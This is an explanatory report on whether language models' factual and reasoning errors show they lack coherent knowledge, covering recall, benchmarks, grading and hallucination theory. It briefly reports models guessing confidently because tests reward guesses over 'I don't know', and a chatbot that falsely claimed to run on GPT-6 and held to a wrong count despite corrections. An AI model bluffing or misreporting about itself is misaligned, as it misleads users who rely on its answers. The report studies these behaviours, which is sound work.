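# Do the factual and reasoning errors of large language models show that they lack coherent knowledge?

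## What an error could tell us about what a model knows

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chat-based models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini hold conversations and answer questions this way. They answer a great many questions correctly, but they also make factual errors, which are false answers to questions about the world. Some of these errors concern facts found in any encyclopedia. Many are systematic, meaning that they recur under predictable conditions. Some critics conclude from this pattern that the models have no coherent knowledge.

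For example, ChatGPT described Harry Shearer, an American comic actor born in Los Angeles, as British. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus bases a general argument on this error in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*. Shearer's birthplace appears on his Wikipedia page and in thousands of other articles, which the model had presumably processed in training. Yet it may call him British one day and American the next, depending on small details of the context. Marcus concludes that the model never combined this material into a "stable, coherent world model", by which he means a lasting internal representation of some part of the world that the system can update.

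Concluding from a model's wrong answers that it lacks knowledge is an inference to the best explanation. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) describe the general form of this inference in *Deflating Deflationism*. If a model has a capability, it should perform robustly on every task for which that capability suffices. When it fails on one such task, we should be less confident that it has the capability, because the capability no longer best explains even its successes. Grzankowski and his colleagues accept this reasoning in principle, but object that a failure counts for little when an equally good explanation of it is compatible with the model having the capability.

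How much an error should lower our confidence that a model knows something depends on how much more likely the error is without that knowledge than with it. If the error is about equally likely either way, we learn almost nothing from it. To estimate these probabilities, we need some idea of how a model gets from a question to an answer.

### How a chat model arrives at an answer

A model's input and output are text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers (about 600 billion in DeepSeek-V3, for example). Given any text, the model uses these parameters to compute a probability for each possible next token.

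Developers set the parameters in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they run the model over an enormous collection of text and gradually adjust the parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. They don't enter facts one by one, but if several sentences in the collection say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester, adjusting the parameters to predict "Boardwalk" in those sentences can store the fact in the parameters, though not as an entry in a table that can be looked up. In this report, an *encoded fact* is one that the model can reproduce in at least one context resembling its training text.

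The second stage, chat training (also known as post-training), turns a program that continues documents into one that replies to people. It shapes the format and tone of answers and whether the model answers "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than an otherwise identical one that abstains. Optimising models for these tests encourages them to hallucinate, which means presenting plausible falsehoods as fact.

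When a question arrives, the model still has only next-token probabilities to work with. An answer usually runs to several tokens, t₁ to tₙ, and its probability is the product of theirs:

P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

A decoding rule then picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. With sampling, a model can give different answers to the same question without any change in its parameters.

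Many recent models also generate text before the final answer, either because the user asks for step-by-step work or because developers trained them to. This text, usually called *thinking*, is produced token by token like any other text. It then becomes part of the context that the answer depends on.

### Five explanations of one wrong answer

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use the example of asking a model which well-known band made its live debut at the Boardwalk. The right answer is Oasis. If a model instead replies "The Stone Roses", another Manchester band that played there, at least five different faults could have produced that reply.

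**The fact is absent.** The training text may not have contained it, or may have mentioned it too rarely for a model of that size to retain it. The model has still learned enough about Manchester and its bands to make a plausible guess. Kalai and his co-authors give a clearer example. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and in three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. We would expect three unrelated dates if nothing in the model's parameters favoured any particular day.

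**The model has encoded the fact but does not recall it.** Recall means producing an encoded fact in answer to a question, without tools or search. Training text about Oasis tends to name the band before the club, whereas the question gives the club and asks for the band. A model may complete "Oasis played their first gig at" correctly and still fail to name the band when given the club. Researchers call this the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails when asked for A given B.

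**The answer gets lost in generation.** A model can assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong answer it outputs. Suppose the right answer is "Oasis", and the first token of the reply is "Oasis" with probability 0.40 and "The" with probability 0.45, because so many band names begin with "The". Suppose also that "Stone Roses" is the most likely continuation after "The", at 0.40. The complete answer "The Stone Roses" then has a probability of 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18, less than half that of "Oasis". Greedy decoding still outputs "The Stone Roses", because it picks the most likely token at each step and so starts with "The". These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is real, and *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives it as one reason not to judge what a model knows by a single generated answer.

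**The procedure is partial.** Some questions need working out, and the model may have a method that covers only some cases. This produces reasoning errors, which are wrong conclusions from information that the model was given or already has. DEEPSEEK has one D, but when asked how many it has, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, and other models went as high as 7. Tokens are part of the trouble. A model may receive "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, and Grzankowski and colleagues liken the resulting miscounts of its Rs to a limit of perception. The Boardwalk question doesn't need working out if the model has the fact. If it doesn't, it could still reason that Oasis formed in Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club of the right period, and that new bands often played there. But if it stopped reasoning slightly earlier,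 the Stone Roses would fit just as well.

**The model holds conflicting information.** Training texts contradict each other, and names are ambiguous. Sheffield also had a club called the Boardwalk, and the Clash played their first gig in that building when it was still the Black Swan. A model that answers "The Clash" may have both facts but connect the question with the wrong city, and it will be marked wrong if the expected answer is "Oasis". Information in the parameters can also conflict with the prompt. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) reports a test in which Llama4-Scout had to write a text using only the supplied data, which dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. The model wrote 1620. This counts as an error because it departs from the data, but 1620 is the true date, and the model could only have learned it in training.

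### What changes when one asks again

One wrong answer rarely separates these explanations. Asking again under altered conditions does better, because they predict different things.

| Explanation | Rephrase or reverse the question | Sample again | Offer multiple choice | Allow thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact absent | Still wrong | Scattered guesses, or one stock guess | Near chance, unless other knowledge rules options out | Little gain, except by inference or luck |
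| Encoded, not recalled | Often right when the question follows the order of the training text | Mostly wrong | Well above chance | Often right |
| Lost in generation | Right whenever the new form avoids the bad first step | Right in a fair share of samples | Usually right | Often right, with some new slips |
| Partial procedure | Right only in forms that the method covers | Similar mistakes recur | Right if the options allow a check | Right if the model can write out the missing steps |
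| Conflicting contents | Answer shifts with wording and context | A few rival answers alternate, or one dominates | Depends on which rivals are among the options | May settle the conflict either way |

These are tendencies, and each test has its complications. Rephrasing looks like the easiest test, but the evidence on it is mixed. Calderon and colleagues compared questions worded much like Wikipedia with conversational versions of the same questions, and found no significant effect in 104 statistical comparisons across 13 models. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tested three small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) on questions that each model consistently answered correctly under a direct prompt. They found that other prompts with the same meaning could produce false answers, sometimes with high certainty. These results are compatible, because a model can have the same success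 rate with two wordings but get different questions right with each. For the Boardwalk question, reversing it to ask where Oasis played their first show is more informative than rephrasing it.

Repeated sampling separates arbitrary errors from stable ones. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes correctly named the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly named G12D. They distinguish such cases from consistent errors, which can come from false training data or systematic failures of reasoning. An occasional right answer is weak evidence of an encoded fact when there are only two serious candidates, because random guessing would often produce it too, but the evidence is stronger when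 the candidates are all the bands that ever played in Manchester. That ChatGPT sometimes calls Shearer American only weakly suggests that the fact is in its parameters, because there are few nationalities that a guess would be likely to land on.

A multiple-choice question requires a model to recognise the answer but not to produce it. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and a model that can rule out two of them on other grounds is right half the time. The wrong options therefore have to be plausible, such as other Manchester bands of the same period rather than the Beatles. Calderon and his co-authors used wrong options of the same type and theme as the answer. They found that reversed questions, which the models had more trouble answering without options, were no harder than direct ones in this format. This is difficult to explain if the link from club to band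 is missing altogether.

Thinking can help a model recall a fact even when the question requires no reasoning. Calderon and his co-authors use Oasis to illustrate three ways it could help. It could make the answers more varied, so that a model that was wrong in all eight samples is now right in two, but still unreliable. It could let the model infer the answer from other facts, as in the example about Manchester clubs above, even if the model had not encoded the answer itself. Or it could help the model recall a fact that it has encoded, in which case the gains should be mainly on encoded facts and the answers should become more consistent. Models trained to think showed this last pattern. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, and less than 20% of those that they had not encoded.

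Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, isolate part of this effect by switching thinking on and off in the same model, so that the parameters stay fixed. In one experiment they replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length, and accuracy on 1,000 short factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The filler contains no information about the questions, so the additional right answers must have come from the parameters. Thinking can also cause errors, since facts invented along the way make a false final answer more likely. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that models trained to think do not recall facts as well as they could by default, and that further training improves their recall, so failure after thinking does not prove that a fact is absent.

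The error on the Boardwalk question would be a failure of recall if the model completed the sentence about Oasis correctly, picked Oasis out of four Manchester bands, named the Stone Roses in all eight samples, and got the right answer after thinking. Naming a different band in every sample, choosing at chance level and being unable to complete the sentence would suggest that the model lacks the fact.

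### Three claims that errors might support

People who argue that errors show a lack of knowledge may mean any of three things. The most modest is that the model lacks the particular fact it got wrong. One wrong answer is some evidence of this, and repeated failures across the tests above are much stronger evidence. Lacking one fact implies very little about what else the model has learned.

A single answer cannot show whether a model's knowledge is coherent, because coherence is the degree to which answers to related questions fit together logically or probabilistically. A model that consistently placed Shearer's birth and childhood in England and called him British would be wrong but coherent. If a model names Oasis when asked about the band's first show, and the Stone Roses when asked about the club's famous debut, it has the fact but is incoherent about it. Marcus's chess example is better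 evidence for his view than Shearer's nationality, because ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight but has made that move in an actual game.

MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* describes a model trained on New York taxi journeys. It gave good directions, but its performance collapsed when researchers closed streets and added detours, and the map implicit in its routes contained streets that do not exist. This was a specialised model rather than a chatbot, and it had plainly learned something about Manhattan. The philosopher Ben Levinstein, interviewed in Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, thinks that language models have partial models of how some things work, alongside shallower rules of thumb. If he is right, we should expect local incoherence, and it would not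 show that the partial models are missing.

The strongest conclusion to draw from a model's errors is that it has no knowledge at all. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) comes close to this view. It reports that ChatGPT did not consistently detect agreement errors such as "the key to the cabinets are", and concludes from such failures that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", which string words together without grasping their meaning. Marcus grants that the models "possess a lot of knowledge", in some ways more than most people, but criticizes how they hold it. The two positions conflict, because a model with no knowledge cannot have incoherent knowledge.

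Scattered failures show a total absence of knowledge only if a model's behaviour directly measures what it has learned. The linguist Roni Katzir takes this view, writing of LLMs that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". Competence is a linguist's term for an underlying capacity, as opposed to performance, its expression on a given occasion. We routinely make this distinction for people. Most of us will sometimes judge "A and B" more probable than A alone, and psychologists do not infer that humans are incapable of judging probabilities. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) responds to Katzir by drawing a similar distinction inside the model, between the probabilities it assigns to pieces of text and the reply it gives when prompted. A model that outputs "The Stone Roses" while giving "Oasis" twice the probability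 shows this gap, which Katzir's view rules out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the distinction also applies to successes, because passing a single test does not establish a capacity.

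## How errors are collected and tested

### From screenshots to surveys

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users posted its mistakes on social media, and Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis asked the public to send in more. *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (Borji, 2023) sorted such examples, most of them from Twitter, into eleven categories, including reasoning, logic, arithmetic, factual errors, coding and bias.

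Many entries are plain mistakes. ChatGPT said that 103 is not a prime number because 3 and 101 divide it evenly. When told that a speaker was 6 when his sister was half his age, it calculated that she would be 73 when he was 70. The right answer is 67. The model seems to have found the three-year gap but added it instead of subtracting it.

In another entry, ChatGPT was asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. It answered no, then correctly gave their densities as about 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre for Jupiter and 0.69 for Saturn. When the user pointed out the conflict, it apologised for writing that Saturn is less than half as dense as Jupiter, which is almost true, and did not correct its false answer. The model had stored both figures, but it generates text from left to right, so it produced "No" before writing the numbers that refute it.

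Some entries are failures only on one reading of the question. Asked how many birds are left on a branch after you shoot one of five, ChatGPT answered four. Borji marks this wrong because the others would fly away. He attributes the mistake to the lack of a "world model", which is also Marcus's diagnosis. But a person who read the question as simple subtraction would give the same answer, so it is poor evidence that ChatGPT lacks something as general as a world model.

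Borji warned that newer versions of ChatGPT might no longer make some of the mistakes in his archive, and the archive already includes one that a newer version had stopped making. An older version could not say what was too small in "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too small", but the version of 30 January 2023 correctly chose the suitcase. Later models have also improved on other kinds of item in the archive, such as the Sally–Anne test, which asks where a character will look for an object that was moved without her seeing. The correct answer is the old place. According to *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), GPT-3 largely failed such tests, while GPT-4o and o1-mini, both from 2024, solve many of the standard ones. Small changes to the story can still make the newer models fail.

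Song and colleagues survey the research that has grown up around such failures, and they classify each failure in two ways. The first is by the type of reasoning involved. *Informal* reasoning covers everyday and social judgment, *formal* reasoning covers logic, mathematics and code, and *embodied* reasoning concerns space, objects and physical action. The second is by the type of failure:

- A *fundamental* failure comes from a model's architecture or training and shows up across many tasks.
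- An *application-specific* limitation affects a particular domain in which people expect the model to be competent.
- A *robustness* failure appears when a model does well on a task until someone makes a minor change to it.

The types of failure overlap. For example, models tend to give too much weight to whatever comes first in a prompt, and the survey counts this as both a fundamental failure and a robustness failure. Calling a failure "fundamental" is also a claim about its cause, which a test of behaviour alone cannot establish. The survey offers three possible causes for such biases: human biases in the training text, an architecture that processes each token using only earlier tokens as context, and chat training that rewards answers preferred by biased human raters. Reordering a prompt can show that order matters, but not which of these causes is responsible.

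The robustness failures are the most informative about whether a model has coherent knowledge. A model that solves one version of a problem but fails another that needs the same facts and steps has at least some of what the problem requires. Failure on every version is better evidence that the model lacks something it needs.

### Scoring short answers

An archive of failures contains only wrong answers, so it cannot show how often a model is wrong. To measure that, researchers need questions the model could also get right and a rule for grading the replies. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, the best-known test of this kind. Each question asks for a short fact and has a single indisputable answer. Replies are graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the ideal model answers as many questions correctly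 as it can while declining those it is not confident about. Google researchers later removed duplicates and faulty reference answers and released 1,000 of the questions as SimpleQA Verified.

Wei and colleagues collected the SimpleQA questions adversarially against GPT-4, favouring questions it got wrong. A model's score therefore doesn't measure the share of ordinary facts it knows. A model that scores 40% might do far better on the questions people usually ask.

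The three grades give rise to several measures. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) reports the share of all questions answered correctly, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, and an F-score, which is the harmonic mean of the two. If c is the share of all questions answered correctly and a is the share attempted, the F-score simplifies to:

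F = 2c / (1 + a)

Suppose one model attempts all 100 questions on a test and gets 40 right, while another attempts 50 and gets 35 right. The first has an F-score of 0.40 and the second 0.47, so the more cautious model scores higher despite giving fewer right answers. The F-score still rewards much guessing, because an extra attempt raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds F/2, which is about 23% for the second model.

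Another language model usually does the grading, because the same fact can take many forms. The grader receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, along with written rules, and the rules differ between studies:

- *Incomplete answers.* Suppose that a question asks for two founders and the reply names one. The rules in *Cortex* (2026) make an incomplete answer incorrect. In the 2025 study that reports the F-score, an answer that is incomplete but contradicts nothing counts as not attempted.
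- *Hedged answers.* *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) marks a false statement as incorrect even if it begins with "I think". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) treats even a random guess as an attempt. *Cortex*, by contrast, puts expressions of uncertainty under "not attempted".
- *Approximate numbers.* The grader in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* accepts "115k" and "124k" as well as "120k", but rejects "113k".

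Changing the grading rules can therefore change the error rate even if the model stays the same. The choice of rules matters most for partial and hesitant replies, where we would most like to know what the model has stored. Under any rules, a model that answers "The Stone Roses" to the Boardwalk question gets the same grade, "incorrect", whichever of the five faults caused the error.

### Designs that separate the explanations

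To tell these faults apart, researchers ask related questions and compare the answers. The table lists the main test designs and what each can and cannot show.

| Design | What changes | What it can tell apart | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single question, asked once | Nothing | None of the five explanations | Whether the error would even recur |
| Minimally changed pair | One detail | A partial procedure from an absent fact, if both versions need the same facts; failed recall from an absent fact, if the change reverses the question | Why that detail causes trouble |
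| Paraphrase | Wording, with the meaning kept the same | An absent fact from the other four, if some wordings succeed more often than guessing would | Which of the other four is at work |
| Repeated sampling | Only the random draw | Loss in generation or conflicting information from a stable failure of recall or procedure | Whether a stable wrong answer is a stock guess or a failure to recall |
| Multiple choice against open answer | Whether the model has to produce the answer or only pick it | Failed recall from an absent fact | Whether the model recognised the answer or eliminated the others |

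**Minimally changed pairs.** If we replace "small" with "large" in the trophy sentence, the answer changes from the suitcase to the trophy. A model that always picks the suitcase gets only the original right, so we would learn little from testing it on that sentence alone. Other pairs change a detail that should make no difference to the answer. For example, the puzzle about the sister could state that she was 3 instead of half of 6. A model that got only this version right would have trouble with the wording or the extra step, not with the idea that an age gap stays constant. Researchers have applied the same method to mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers.

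**Paraphrases.** Song and colleagues cite work in which slight rewording led models to contradict their own moral judgments. But a model that samples its answers can also contradict itself when the wording stays the same. So testers have to ask each version several times and check whether the answers differ more between wordings than within the same wording. A paraphrase can also change the task by accident. For example, mentioning when a band was active rules out some wrong answers.

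**Repeated sampling.** DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK in all ten trials. Ten failures are enough to rule out that a model is usually right, but not that it is occasionally right. A model that succeeded 26% of the time would still fail all ten trials about one time in twenty.

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question can influence a model's answer, so a careful tester shuffles them and repeats the question. Models also sometimes ignore the options. Borji's archive has a question about where on a river you could hold a cup upright and catch water, with a waterfall, a bridge and a mountain as the options. ChatGPT recommended a slow-moving pool. Borji found this somewhat reasonable but thought "waterfall" was more appropriate. A strict grader would have marked the answer wrong.

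### Errors in everyday use

Laboratory tests usually run a fixed version of a model without web access. People use chatbots under less controlled conditions, and fact-checkers and journalists have begun to test them under those conditions.

*A benchmark for AI to build trust* (2026) describes a trial in which Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models replied with misinformation, some of it after the charity had published articles about the claims. The charity counted dozens of major errors and then set up a more regular test. Its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day and judge the answers on five criteria. One is consistency, which means giving materially the same answer over time and across different wordings.

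Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* presents the first results, which cover ten weeks and 22 questions, from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The chatbots were accurate and reliable on many questions, and none repeated the core misinformation about the more sensitive topics. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. In a handful of cases the chatbots were clearly inconsistent, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

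A chatbot's answer can change between Sunday and Monday for more reasons than it can between two samples in a laboratory. The chatbot may have drawn different tokens at random or found a different web page, or its developer may have updated it overnight. Only random drawing would mean that the same parameters gave different answers to the same input, which is the case that bears on whether the model's stored knowledge is coherent. Asking several times on the same day would help to separate random variation from the other causes. The mistakes about the four nations more likely come from conflicting information, since a model's training text includes both English and Scottish rules, often without labels to distinguish them.

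Other everyday tests are larger. The Open Data Institute tested 11 models on questions about British public services. It found that small and open models could compete with large and closed ones, but that the quality of answers varied widely, with a "long tail" of unusual results. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union, journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated more than 3,000 answers about the news, in 14 languages, from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. DW, one of the participating broadcasters, reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 31% had serious problems with sources, but only 20% contained major factual errors. The 45% figure is therefore a poor measure of false belief, or of what the models have stored, because it includes faults such as citing the wrong article for a correctly reported event.

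The most widely shared error of 2026 was a miscount of the letter E in "seventeen". A video maker known as Husk asked GPT-Live-1, OpenAI's new voice model, for the count on the day of its release in July (Dellinger, 2026, *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker*). The model answered two, but the correct answer is four.

Husk tried again in September, and this time ChatGPT's voice mode answered three, as Landymore (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User*, the original report in Futurism. The chatbot spelled the word correctly, letter by letter, but still gave the total as three and kept to this answer after repeated corrections. It had also told Husk that it was running on GPT-6, then OpenAI's flagship model. An OpenAI employee replied to the video that voice mode still used GPT-Live-1, which could pass difficult questions to a stronger model but had not done so here.

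This was a reasoning error, because the model had just produced all the information it needed. It spelled correctly but then gave a wrong total, which points to a faulty counting procedure related to how models process letters. The error is not evidence about GPT-6, which took no part in the conversation, or about how GPT-Live-1 would do in writing or with time to think. Landymore takes the video as a reminder that chatbots are "as prone as ever" to failing simple questions, but showing a trend requires error rates from at least two dates, which one conversation cannot supply.

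### What a catalogue can prove

Husk regularly films voice mode's mistakes, and few people would have shared a conversation in which it counted correctly. Any collection of errors sent in by the public has the same selection bias. People try many questions, keep the failures and discard the successes, so nobody knows how many attempts produced the collection.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. If a model gets a simple question wrong with probability ε, and users try n questions independently, the probability that they find at least one error is:

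P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If a model gets one in a thousand questions wrong, the chance of at least one error in 10,000 questions is more than 99.99%. If it gets one in five wrong, the chance is practically 100%. Some embarrassing failures are therefore almost equally likely from a very reliable model and a very unreliable one, so finding them is almost no evidence of which kind we have. A long list of failures doesn't help much either when millions of people contribute to it. A chatbot that answers ten million simple questions a day and gets 99.9% of them right still makes 10,000 mistakes a day.

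A confirmed failure disproves the claim that a model never makes a certain mistake, which can matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to rely on the model unsupervised. The critics' conclusion that models lack coherent knowledge depends instead on how often errors occur, on which questions, and in what pattern.

As catalogues age, they can also make models look more capable than they are. Counting the Rs in "strawberry" was once a famous failure, and Dellinger notes that most models now get it right, though perhaps only because developers trained them on it. Borji suggested using his archive to generate training data as well as test data. Once a model has been trained on an item, that item loses most of its value as a test, because the model can learn the answer without learning the method. A simple check is to ask about other words of similar length and difficulty. A model should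 do about as well on those if it has learned to count letters, but worse if it has only learned that "strawberry" has three Rs.

Critics can answer the charge that they choose their examples selectively by showing that the pattern a failure suggests also holds on new questions and in new models. The choice of the original example cannot explain such a result. According to Song and colleagues, research on reasoning failures typically starts with a simple test that exposes a striking failure, then uses larger evaluations to establish how general it is. These evaluations rule out selection only if researchers fix the rule for generating questions in advance and count every result, including the successes.

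Another user asked GPT-Live-1 to count the Rs in "strawberry", and it had trouble with that too. Together with Husk's two attempts, this makes a general weakness in counting letters more plausible than a problem with one word. But these are only a handful of attempts that people chose to publish, and testing a random sample of dictionary words would give far better evidence. There is firmer support for the finding that models are sensitive to small changes in stories like the Sally–Anne test, since several research groups have found this sensitivity, and it persisted in models that could solve the standard versions.

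Surveys also have a selection problem, because they collect papers that report failures. A researcher who looks for a weakness and finds none has less to publish, and researchers rarely keep studying a weakness that newer models no longer show. A survey can establish that a pattern of failure is real, but it is poor evidence of how much of a model's behaviour fits that pattern.

Some researchers have built catalogues that avoid most of these problems. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) asked four models that reason before answering to predict the output of 427 pieces of computer code. They chose 12 inputs for each piece, including extreme and invalid ones, and ran the code to get the right answers. The models were right 85–98% of the time. The researchers then read the reasoning behind the wrong answers, found the first statement at which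 it departed from what the code does, and sorted the errors into nine categories, including miscalculation, skipping a statement, misreading the input and misreporting the final output.

This catalogue includes the total number of cases tested, the names of the models and correct answers that nobody can dispute. The researchers also tested whether miscalculation explained some of the errors. They took the cases in which a model had miscalculated and let it use a tool that supplied reliable intermediate results, which corrected 58% of them. In the corrected cases, the model could follow the program well enough to reach the right output once it no longer had to do all the arithmetic itself.

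## Facts a model never learned, and why it answers anyway

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, and the simplest explanation is that its parameters did not contain the real one. We still need to explain why a model that has processed so much text lacks the fact, and why it gave a date when it was asked to do so only if it knew. Ignorance and guessing have different causes, and we can learn different things from them about what a model knows.

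### Facts missing from the training text

Kalai and colleagues trace some false answers to pre-training. They prove that a model that imitates its training text well will produce falsehoods even if the text contains none. The proof connects producing true statements with the seemingly easier task of recognising them.

Suppose we mix true statements from the training text with an equal number of random false ones, then try to sort the true from the false. We can use any language model to do this, because it assigns a probability to every statement. We classify a statement as true if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements.

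Sorting mistakes then imply mistakes in the model's own writing. A false statement above the threshold has enough probability that the model will sometimes produce it. True statements below the threshold take one more step. If the model imitates its training text well, its output falls below the threshold about as often as the training text does. But there are far fewer true statements than false ones, and those below the threshold each have a tiny probability, so most of what the model produces there must be false. Adding the two cases together gives:

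error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model's output exceeds the threshold and how often the training text does. Pre-training tends to push δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down.

A model will therefore write falsehoods wherever it can't tell true statements from false ones. Birthdays are a good example, because no pattern connects a person to a date. Einstein's birthday appears in many texts, but a less famous person's may appear only in an obituary, or nowhere. Kalai and his co-authors use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many birthdays are missing from a model's training text. Suppose the text contains 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them are the only mention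 of that person's birthday. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't give that person's birthday. So about 20% of new birthday statements should also be about people whose birthdays aren't in the text. The model can only guess those birthdays, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

The full theorem subtracts some corrections. If s is the share of statements whose fact appears only once, and N is the number of statements, then for birthdays, with at least 99% probability:

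error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If s is 20%, N is 100 million statements and δ is zero, the model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. If N is only a million, that minimum falls to about 8%.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training data gives an estimate of how many never appear. This does not imply that models forget facts they have seen only once, because the proof includes a procedure that memorises every fact it has seen, even once, and errs only on the rest.

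The theorem assumes that the answers are random and independent, that each can be written in only one way, and that the questions come from the same distribution as the training text. It also assumes that the training text is free of errors, though errors in real text would only increase the model's errors. The most important assumption is that δ is small, which is reasonable after pre-training but may not hold after chat training. For example, the probabilities that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning, a form of chat training based on rewards, but less so afterwards. Hallucination is therefore not inevitable for every system. Kalai and his co-authors point out that a program could answer some questions with a database and a calculator, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate.

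An earlier version of the theorem, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala (2024), did not cover questions or "I don't know" responses. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, it also had no notion of truth separate from the training data. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one. The 2025 version lets us define errors as falsehoods, the kind of error that matters for knowledge.

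The sorting inequality also covers errors that have nothing to do with missing facts. A model that uses only the previous two words can't determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" came too early in the sentence. It will get at least half of such sentences wrong however much text it is trained on. The argument about rare facts therefore explains only some errors. It fits errors about Kalai's birthday well, but not errors about Harry Shearer's nationality, which appears in thousands of articles.

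### Facts that do not fit

A model can also lose a fact it has seen, because its parameters can hold far less information than the training text contains. In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) calculate how many errors this limit must cause in an idealised case.

They imagine N questions, each with K equally likely answers and no pattern among them. A learner sees the answers to M of the questions, stores what it can in B bits of memory, and then has to answer questions drawn from all N. Its error rate satisfies:

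error rate ≥ (M/N) × d(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

The first part covers questions whose answers the learner has seen, and the second covers those whose answers it never saw, where it can only guess. In the first part, d(B/M) is the lowest error rate that any method could achieve with B/M bits of memory per fact. It is zero if there is enough memory to store every answer exactly, and rises as the memory per fact shrinks, so a learner with too little memory will get some answers wrong even though it has seen them.

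For example, storing one of ten possible answers takes about 3.3 bits, so 160 bits can hold about 48 answers exactly. If the learner has to fit 50 answers into the same memory, it will get at least 1.1% of them wrong. With 500 answers, it will get at least 65% wrong, compared with 90% for pure guessing.

If a learner has seen 2,000 answers out of 5,000, the best way of spreading its memory thinly over all 2,000 would get 14.5% of all questions right, by Wang and his co-authors' figures. Storing 48 answers perfectly and ignoring the others would get only 10.9%. Training that rewards only accuracy would therefore favour many faint memories over a few exact ones, at least in this idealised case. A faint memory makes the right answer somewhat more likely but not reliable, which blurs the line between having a fact and lacking it.

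Wang and colleagues also looked for this effect in real models. They made up thousands of names, assigned each a random digit, and taught the pairs to Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of added ones, called an adapter. With a medium-sized adapter, the model got 3% of 512 facts wrong, 38% of 8,192 and 86% of 28,672. An adapter four times as large reduced the error on 8,192 facts to about 11%. The model had seen all of these facts in training.

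The experiment shows that learning more facts can make a model recall each one less reliably, and that adding parameters helps. It is weaker evidence of a hard limit on memory. Storing 28,672 digits takes only about 12 kilobytes, far less than an adapter with millions of parameters could hold in principle, so the training method probably used the space inefficiently. We also don't know how far results for random digits apply to facts that models learn in pre-training. Calderon and colleagues' tests suggest that the strongest models have stored most of the Wikipedia facts they were asked about.

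A model is more sensitive to wording when its memory of a fact is weak. After learning 512 facts, a 32-billion-parameter model got 3.5% of direct questions wrong and 15% of paraphrased ones. Such errors can look like incoherence when the cause is weak memory. Facts that depend on each other are also easier to store. When each group of ten questions depended on a single underlying fact, the error rate on 8,192 questions fell from 45% to 9%. Limited memory therefore favours storing connected knowledge over storing each answer separately.

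### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

A model that hasn't learned a fact could answer "I don't know." Pre-training does little to teach this, because the model learns to imitate text, and people who don't know someone's birthday seldom write to say so. In a proof by Kalai and his co-authors, the model writes "I don't know" only as often as the phrase appears in the training text, whether or not it has learned the fact.

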